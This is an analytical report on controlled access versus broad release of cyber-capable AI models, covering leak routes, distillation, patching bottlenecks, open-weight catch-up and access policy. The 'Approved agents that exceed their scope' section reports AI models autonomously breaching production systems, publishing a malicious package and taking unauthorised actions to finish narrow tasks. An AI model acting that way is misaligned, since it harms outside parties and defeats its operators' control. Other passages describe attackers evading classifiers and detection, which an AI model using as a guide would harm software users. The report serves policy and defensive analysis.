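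An exploit for a zero-day can stay useful longer than one for a flaw that already has a patch, so a customer's findings on unpatched flaws are worth stealing even without access to the model. A thief who copies the files from the customer's server never sends the model a prompt, so the developer's monitoring can't detect the theft. Customers can reduce the loss by reporting flaws quickly and limiting who can read the findings.

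The developer can't take back a leaked exploit, but it can search the model's saved answers to find which flaw the exploit uses, then warn the software's maintainers. It can't do this if the customer has zero data retention or if the developer has deleted the answers.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's responses to a large set of prompts. AI companies do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes leakage when someone secretly collects the responses of a model they have no permission to copy.

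Anthropic says it has disrupted such campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February. It attributes the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba. At its peak, that campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these labs, and outsiders cannot easily check its attributions. All the campaigns targeted publicly available models, and Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

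Distillation on this scale would be hard to hide in a restricted programme. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign averaged roughly 850 exchanges per account per day. A Specialized Access customer has at most 25 users, and each would have to produce 120,000 exchanges a day to match that campaign's peak daily total. But an attacker may not need that many. In its own research, Anthropic significantly improved a student model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

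Mythos's abilities can also leak through Fable, which the public can use and which has the same weights. Anthropic found that a model distilled from collected exchanges can help with dangerous cyber or biological work even when those exchanges contain little about either subject. This makes sense if skill at exploits comes largely from general coding and reasoning, as it did with Mythos Preview. A lab that trained a model on Fable's answers to ordinary programming questions could therefore acquire some of the abilities Anthropic restricts in Mythos, without Claude's safeguards.

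Those safeguards seem to make the direct route harder. According to Anthropic, the Chinese lab Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity but gave up when the classifiers spoiled the results. It then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model, whose safeguards it thought were weaker.

Anthropic now replaces the model's detailed reasoning with a summary, which is less useful for training other models, and bans accounts it can link to a distillation campaign. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Bans can limit how much future student models learn, but they don't affect existing ones.

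### Theft of the weights

A thief who copied the weights could keep using the model without the developer's involvement, as anyone can with an open-weight model. The copy would lose its advantage only as rivals released comparable models.

The consequences of a theft depend partly on how the developer separates its public and restricted models. Someone who stole Fable would also have Mythos, but someone who stole GPT-5.6 Sol would not have GPT-5.6-Cyber and would at first still face Sol's trained refusals.

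Customers with hosted access never hold the weights, so approving more of them does not create more copies to steal. The risk of theft depends more on how many companies and data centres run the model and how many people can administer those systems.

In October, researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages. Anthropic said that nobody had accessed the model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and closed the access the same day. The weights were evidently better protected than the office systems, but a thief could still use messages and personnel files to choose whom to target next.

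### Misuse of the public models

Two groups of attackers have done a lot with generally available models less capable than Fable. Anthropic describes one as Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who had Claude search network equipment for flaws around the clock. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The other group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI agents to rewrite its malicious software whenever a security product detected it.

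These are cases that Anthropic detected and considered especially notable, so they are weak evidence of how common misuse is. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos, but it may have missed some, particularly among customers whose prompts it does not keep. It wrote in its September system card that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1, the public version.

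If a developer tightens the safeguards on a public model, an attacker may switch to another model. The virology platform that Anthropic banned in May sent the questions Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. Tighter safeguards can still reduce harm if the alternative is less capable. A researcher planning risky work on bird flu used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic's stronger models blocked such requests. Anthropic judged that the help the researcher got was mainly clerical.

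### How the risk grows with the number of customers

Suppose each customer has the same probability *p* of being compromised in a given month, independently of the others. The chance that none of the *n* customers is compromised that month is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The two rates below are invented for illustration.

| Customers | *p* = 0.1% a month | *p* = 0.01% a month |
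|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | 18.1% |

Making each customer ten times less likely to be compromised lets the developer admit ten times as many customers at about the same overall risk. The risk also builds up over time. With 200 customers, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is about 91% at the higher rate and 21% at the lower one. A developer with a large programme should therefore treat stolen accounts as a normal event and plan for them.

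A developer can limit how long each account compromise lasts. At a rate of one compromise per 1,000 customers a month, 2,000 customers would suffer two a month on average. If a thief kept access for three weeks each time, about 1.4 stolen accounts would be active on an average day. If the developer or customer caught each thief within a day, the average would fall to about 0.07.

The calculation leaves out people such as the contractor in the April case, who had access without being a customer. It also treats a company with 75 approved users the same as a lone researcher, although each additional login gives an attacker another target.

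Assuming that compromises are independent is a more serious error, because customers share suppliers. Anthropic reports that attackers broke into one software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers, the size Project Glasswing was due to reach after its June expansion. Suppose 200 approved customers all rely on one login service, which has a 0.1% chance each month of a breach that compromises all of them. This raises the chance of at least one compromise only from 18.1% to 18.2%, but it doubles the average number of compromised customers from 0.2 to about 0.4 a month.

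Developers that consider only the chance of at least one leak would overlook the risk of customers sharing a supplier. Encouraging customers to use different suppliers would help, though it might push some towards worse ones. Being able to quickly suspend every customer of a particular supplier would also help.

### Approved agents that exceed their scope

A restricted model can cause harm even if nobody steals or shares anything. An AI agent that a customer authorises to test one system may attack another. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had autonomously compromised outside systems, in an incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model it was about to offer in Daybreak Red, had not been involved.

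The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests, and on 30 July it reported three incidents (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). One Claude model got into a production database. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts its first search had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. This was another case of one supplier's mistake causing several failures, since the same outside partner had built all four tests.

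A test by the UK's AI Security Institute came closer to what an approved customer might do. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which the model used to take a series of unauthorised actions. As in Anthropic's tests, the model was running without cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to models that reasoned towards convenient conclusions and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

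Identity checks do not help here, because the user may have done nothing wrong. Protection has to come from controls on the network and on the agent's actions. The developer can stop an agent after discovering the problem, but cannot remove a malicious package from the 15 systems that have already downloaded it.

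## Controlled access compared with broad release

Supporters of controlled access want vetted defenders to have a dual-use model before attackers have anything as good. Supporters of broad release want every defender to have it, because they expect attackers to get an equivalent soon whatever the developer does. "Broad release" can mean offering a hosted model to the public with safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable, or publishing the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their weights private, so they differ mainly over how many defenders to admit and how quickly.

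### The case for a head start

An attacker and a defender who search the same code with the same model will find many of the same flaws. The attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while the defender has to repair all of them and wait for users to install the repairs. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker will probably finish first. Earlier access gives the defender a chance to find and repair flaws before the attacker has the model.

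Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is the best public example of a defender using that time well. It fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026 after getting Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, or 30 a month, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Other Glasswing members had similar results. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity, and that a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches.

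The restricted model accounts for only part of Mozilla's success in hardening Firefox. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) credits both much more capable models and Mozilla's much better methods for steering them and filtering out false leads. Better methods also help with public models. Mozilla also has engineers who can write the fixes and a product that updates itself, which many software projects lack.

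### What Glasswing had found and fixed by May

Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic gave no total for the partners' patches and withheld most details to protect users who had not yet updated. It gave more detail on its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The table combines the scan figures with the dashboard totals for 22 May, which Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. "Disclosed" means that Anthropic had reported the flaw to the maintainers.

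| Stage | All severities | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Found, by Mythos Preview's own estimate | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | Not given | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | Not given | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | Not given | 1,094 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Patched | 97 | 75 |
| Patched, with a public advisory | 88 | 65 |

Mythos Preview first estimated each flaw's severity. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, then tried to reproduce the flaw and rated its severity again. The reviewers confirmed that 90.6% of the findings they assessed were real, but only 62.4% were both real and as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic used these results to project that its scan had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. The projection assumes that the 1,752 assessed findings were typical of the other 4,450.

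The 530 disclosed flaws are less certain than the 1,094 confirmed ones. Some maintainers had asked for reports before they were reviewed, so Anthropic sent them 1,129 unreviewed reports. It counted 175 of these as high or critical severity based only on the model's estimate.

Only 75 of the 530 flaws (about 14%) had a known patch. Anthropic gave three reasons: it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before a finder publishes a flaw, some projects patch without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. The first two should have mattered less by the autumn, so later figures are a better test of whether overloaded maintainers were holding up patches.

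### Why patching became the bottleneck

A model can search a thousand projects in parallel, but a person then has to reproduce each finding, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, has to understand the report and design a fix that doesn't break anything else. Fixing a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average. Maintainers were also dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

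Suppose the maintainers of a library receive ten valid reports of flaws a month and can repair four. After six months they will have repaired 24, and 36 will be waiting. If a second team starts searching and doubles the number of reports, the maintainers will still have repaired 24, but 96 will be waiting. The second team helps only if it finds a flaw worse than those already waiting, which the maintainers can then repair first.

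Giving more people the ability to find vulnerabilities is much more useful when they can also fix them. By May, customers of Claude Security had used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic said this was faster than its open-source work mainly because the companies were fixing their own code. It did not say how serious the vulnerabilities were, so the total is not directly comparable with the 97 open-source patches. Still, the result suggests that a weaker model used by a code's owner can do more good than a stronger model whose findings are sent to a volunteer.

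A developer that wants to widen access should favour software vendors, maintainers and teams that write patches over researchers who would search the same popular libraries for flaws again. Anthropic moved partly in this direction in June, when many Glasswing members were already using Mythos Preview to write patches and check code before release. Checking code before release is especially valuable because a flaw caught then needs no disclosure or update.

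The patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users, adds to the pressure. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reported that in September attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a widely used platform for storing code, one day after its disclosure. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each.

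Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that, in these attacks, a user only had to visit a web page for it to read files from the computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers worked offline and could not repeat the result with Chrome, and a real attacker would still have to bring victims to the page. Even so, a project that uses AI to write more fixes without shipping them faster gives attackers more unshipped fixes to work from.

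### Outside checks on Anthropic's figures

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has followed Glasswing since its launch. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. Counts of "high or critical" flaws based on the model's own ratings are therefore probably much too high. The outside firms' reviews in May also suggested this.

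In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings. The ledger marked 217 of them as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and 1,654 as duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, while Anthropic claimed that 94.2% of its findings were true positives. Both figures could be right, because a reviewer can confirm that a bug is real while the maintainer decides that it poses no security risk. Volunteer maintainers still have to spend time reading such reports.

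The figure of 217 fixes makes the programme look worse than it was. Most of the 37,966 findings were candidates that nobody had yet reported to a maintainer, so nobody could have fixed them. The ledger also lags, and in September it showed 202 fixes while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 findings patched. Garrity criticised this mismatch, which made Anthropic's records hard to check.

In *Glasswing*, a German review of the dispute, Cornelißen (2026) accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism but notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and fixes it quietly, the fix does not appear in the public record. Glasswing should have worked best on the partners' own code, so the record leaves out much of the likely benefit, and Anthropic's most favourable claims have no independent check.

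By late November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If these totals count the same things as the May dashboard, the share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a confirmed patch had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. By then, the 90-day disclosure window had closed on the early reports, so maintainers were overloaded. Anthropic plans to shorten the window to 30 days for high and critical flaws in January 2027. That would give attackers less time to find the same flaws, but would put more pressure on maintainers who are already behind.

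Counting patches does not establish how many attacks the programme prevented. VulnCheck attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers might have ignored them anyway. A count also gives a flaw in an obscure plugin the same weight as one that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. The wolfSSL flaw would have let an attacker create a convincing fake of a bank's website.

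OpenAI has published less that outsiders can check. In August, it listed flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and an operating system kernel, three critical flaws in a popular database, and at least five in a mobile operating system. Google had fixed the V8 flaw. For the others, OpenAI said only that it was working with others on disclosure and repair. By the standard applied to Glasswing, OpenAI has shown that its models find flaws but not how many its customers have repaired.

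### How long the head start lasted

In July, Anthropic's forecast that many rivals would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months looked pessimistic. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a set of cyber tests, while leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at building exploits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. The company gave selected security partners access first and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks. This was also a staged deployment, but the delay was only about as long as a maintainer needs to patch one serious flaw.

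Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 165 |
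| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October | 171 |

In mid-October, the best open-weight model therefore performed about as well as the closed ones had in March or April, so Lee and Barry estimate a lag of six to seven months. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The table also shows that Anthropic had little lead over OpenAI. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI offered to the public with safeguards, scored three points below the model that Anthropic was giving to 50 organisations.

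The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap differently, as the time between the two models' releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. By the same method, GLM-5.3 would be four to five months behind, so the two estimates roughly agree. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

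On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, five months after the release of Mythos 5. AISI had each model attack simulated company networks. On the first network, Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42.

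Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and the networks had no staff defending them. Neither model broke into AISI's hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, and anyone can download it. Anthropic's forecast was therefore about right on timing, and slightly late for this one company. It has not yet come true for "many" companies, and the twelve months run until June 2027.

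Defenders who joined earlier had a longer head start. If it ended when the Kimi weights were released in November, the first Glasswing partners had about seven months. The organisations that joined in June had at most five, and ENISA, which confirmed its access to Mythos 5 in September, had about two. Researchers who applied in October had roughly a month. The end date is inexact because AISI tested attacks on networks, not the search for flaws in code. A well-funded state may also have had its own equivalent model earlier.

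### The case for broad release

One of the best arguments for broad release is Anthropic's own estimate that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the strongest tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, a programme with 200 members covered one in a thousand.

Supporters of controlled access can reply that coverage matters little when the members write software that everyone uses. That is true for flaws in shared software, but Microsoft cannot repair a hospital's badly configured network or the booking system a contractor wrote for the hospital ten years ago. The hospital needs its own tools, or a firm that can use them on its behalf.

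A second argument is that defenders have limited time. If attackers will have an equivalent model in about six months, a defender who spends four of them on a waiting list loses most of the benefit. OpenAI relied on this argument in August when it described the window for defenders as narrowing. It accepted that reduced safeguards carry extra risk from customers who misuse the models and from models that misbehave, but thought wide access for defenders was worth it. The argument supports admitting defenders quickly more strongly than it supports admitting everyone, because admitting everyone would give attackers the ability immediately instead of about six months later.

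Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had come out in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. He expected attacks to accelerate, but no sudden jump in risk. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he reconsidered the claim after "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, and wrote that he largely stood by it but was nervous about it.

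GLM-5.3 is an imperfect guide to what would have happened in April because, by the time its weights came out, Mozilla, Cloudflare and dozens of other organisations had spent more than four months repairing their software. Attackers using weights published in April would have faced the same software without those repairs. One would expect a quiet September whether open weights are harmless or the head start worked. A month is also a short time for attackers to build new operations and for victims to notice them.

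Open-weight models have benefits that hosted access cannot match. They are safe from a government shutdown, let a company keep its private code on its own servers, and can be much cheaper. In AISI's July tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model also got less far. Attackers benefit from the lower prices too, and they don't have many safeguards to remove. In a test described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks.

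### Market power and the right to choose

In April, Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity", according to Axios. Glasswing was open to this objection because the security vendors Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview in April, while a small competitor without an invitation had to wait until October to apply for a Mythos model. In those six months, the large vendors could fix problems in their own products, learn how to work with the model and tell their customers that they had it.

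OpenAI selected participants too, though less visibly. It named the same three companies among its participants in April, and its Daybreak criterion of strengthening the wider ecosystem also favours large vendors. Even an open programme can be unequal in practice, because these models use a lot of computing power and some defenders cannot pay for it.

Denying a large vendor early access to be fair to its competitors would have hurt its customers. A developer can reduce the vendor's advantage by setting a date when other firms may apply and by asking early members to publish what they learn. Cisco published the specification for a system like the one it uses to evaluate findings. The specification helps a smaller firm with its method but doesn't give it access to the model.

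*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes taking decisions about who can use a model away from developers. It separates how a company ships a model from who is entitled to use it, and sets out three levels of access: open models for learning, models for identified users in research and development, and the most capable systems for vetted organisations. National AI safety institutes or an international standards body would publish the criteria and the evidence required for each level. A small testing firm would then know what it had to prove, and a developer could not quietly favour its best customers.

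A public body that decides who gets access could still favour some customers. The Trump administration published no criteria when it approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Toh and Jain's proposal would address this by requiring published rules, though they acknowledge that regulators' thresholds tend to be slow and coarse. Their rule against downloadable weights for the most capable models would also need the cooperation of countries such as China. Otherwise, American defenders would have to be vetted while attackers downloaded Chinese models such as Kimi.

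### Three ways to give defenders an advantage

Differential access means shaping who gets an AI ability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. A developer can take one of three approaches:

- Promote access. For lower-risk abilities, the developer makes the model widely available and encourages defenders to adopt it, for instance with subsidies or early access.
- Manage access. For riskier abilities, it checks who the users are, gives them different permissions and monitors what they do.
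- Deny by default. For the most dangerous abilities, it admits only a select few. Others may get a service instead, such as a penetration test that an approved operator carries out for them.

The choice between controlled access and broad release depends on the model's capabilities, the developer's goals, and the defender's maturity and criticality. Maturity is the defender's ability to use the model securely, and criticality is how much other people depend on the defender. The difficult cases are organisations with high criticality and low maturity.

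A hypothetical water company serves 300,000 people, has two IT staff, and buys its pump-control software from a vendor. It has an obvious need for a model that can write exploits for pump controllers, but its two busy IT staff would have to protect the account. The developer should deny access to that ability by default and let an approved testing firm examine a copy of the company's system. The company would receive the report and the repairs.

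The same company could reasonably be given managed access to investigate a break-in, once it had secure logins and someone trained to use the model. Public models can sort alerts, check its website's code and plan updates, but the company may not know this, so the developer should promote access for these tasks, as OpenAI has done with subsidies for critical infrastructure operators. The company might benefit most if the pump vendor used a restricted model to repair the controller software. The company would not need access to that model itself, but it would still have to install the update.

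So one organisation may need all three approaches, each for a different ability. The right approach also changes over time. In April, the ability to build a browser exploit from a recent patch was a reason to restrict Mythos Preview. By the end of October, Ament and colleagues had built one with a model that anyone could download, which made it much harder to justify denying that ability to competent defenders.

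### An illustrative calculation

A simple model can show how the benefits and the risk of leakage interact. Let *n* be the number of customers, *b* the defensive benefit of each customer per month, *p* the monthly chance that a given customer leaks access, and *L* the loss if at least one does. With the leak formula from the previous section, the monthly net value is:

*V* = *nb* − [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] × *L*

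The numbers below are invented and the units arbitrary. *L* is 1,000 throughout. "Ordinary" customers have a benefit of 0.8 and a leak probability of 0.1%. "Priority" customers, such as well-secured makers of widely used software, have a benefit of 5 and a leak probability of 0.02%.

| Customers admitted | Total benefit | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary | 40 | 48.8 | −8.8 |
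| 200 ordinary | 160 | 181.4 | −21.4 |
| 2,000 ordinary | 1,600 | 864.8 | +735 |
| 50 priority | 250 | 10.0 | +240 |
| 50 priority and 150 ordinary | 370 | 147.9 | +222 |

The order in which a developer admits customers greatly affects the value of a release. A developer gains 240 a month by starting with 50 priority customers but loses value by starting with 50 ordinary ones. Adding 150 ordinary customers to the priority group lowers the total by 18, because they bring 120 in benefit and about 138 in expected loss. The developer should delay admitting these customers or first make them more secure.

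Waiting helps because *L* falls as rivals catch up. A thief gains less from stolen access to Mythos when a free model can do nearly the same things. Suppose *L* falls steadily to zero over six months. After two months it is 667, and access for the priority group alone is worth 243. Adding the 150 ordinary customers raises that to 271, whereas without the wait the same expansion lowered the value by 18. This is a good reason to expand in steps, even if the customers haven't changed. But a developer that waits until *L* reaches zero also uses up the whole head start.

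The positive result for 2,000 customers should be treated with caution, because the formula counts the loss only once, however many customers leak. That is appropriate if a single leak releases something permanent, such as a copy of the model's abilities. Stolen logins should be counted separately, because each one gives another attacker access until someone closes the account. If every leak causes a loss of 1,000, an ordinary customer has an expected loss of 1 a month and a benefit of 0.8. The net monthly benefit is then −10 for 50 customers, −40 for 200 and −400 for 2,000. The case for the largest programme therefore depends on which kind of leak the developer expects.

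The model also assumes that each new customer adds as much benefit as the last. The patching bottleneck makes this unlikely for customers who search shared open-source code. If maintainers could patch only enough to produce 300 units of benefit a month, the mixed group of 200 would be worth 152 instead of 222, well below the value of the priority group alone. Customers who repair their own code would not hit that limit.

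The model also ignores the possibilities that customers may leak together through a shared supplier, that an approved agent may attack the wrong system, and that a company left off the list may lose business to one that is on it. It also assigns a value of zero to admitting nobody. That was roughly right in April, when few attackers had anything comparable. In December, attackers can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a developer that keeps a stronger model from a competent defender leaves that defender worse off than before.
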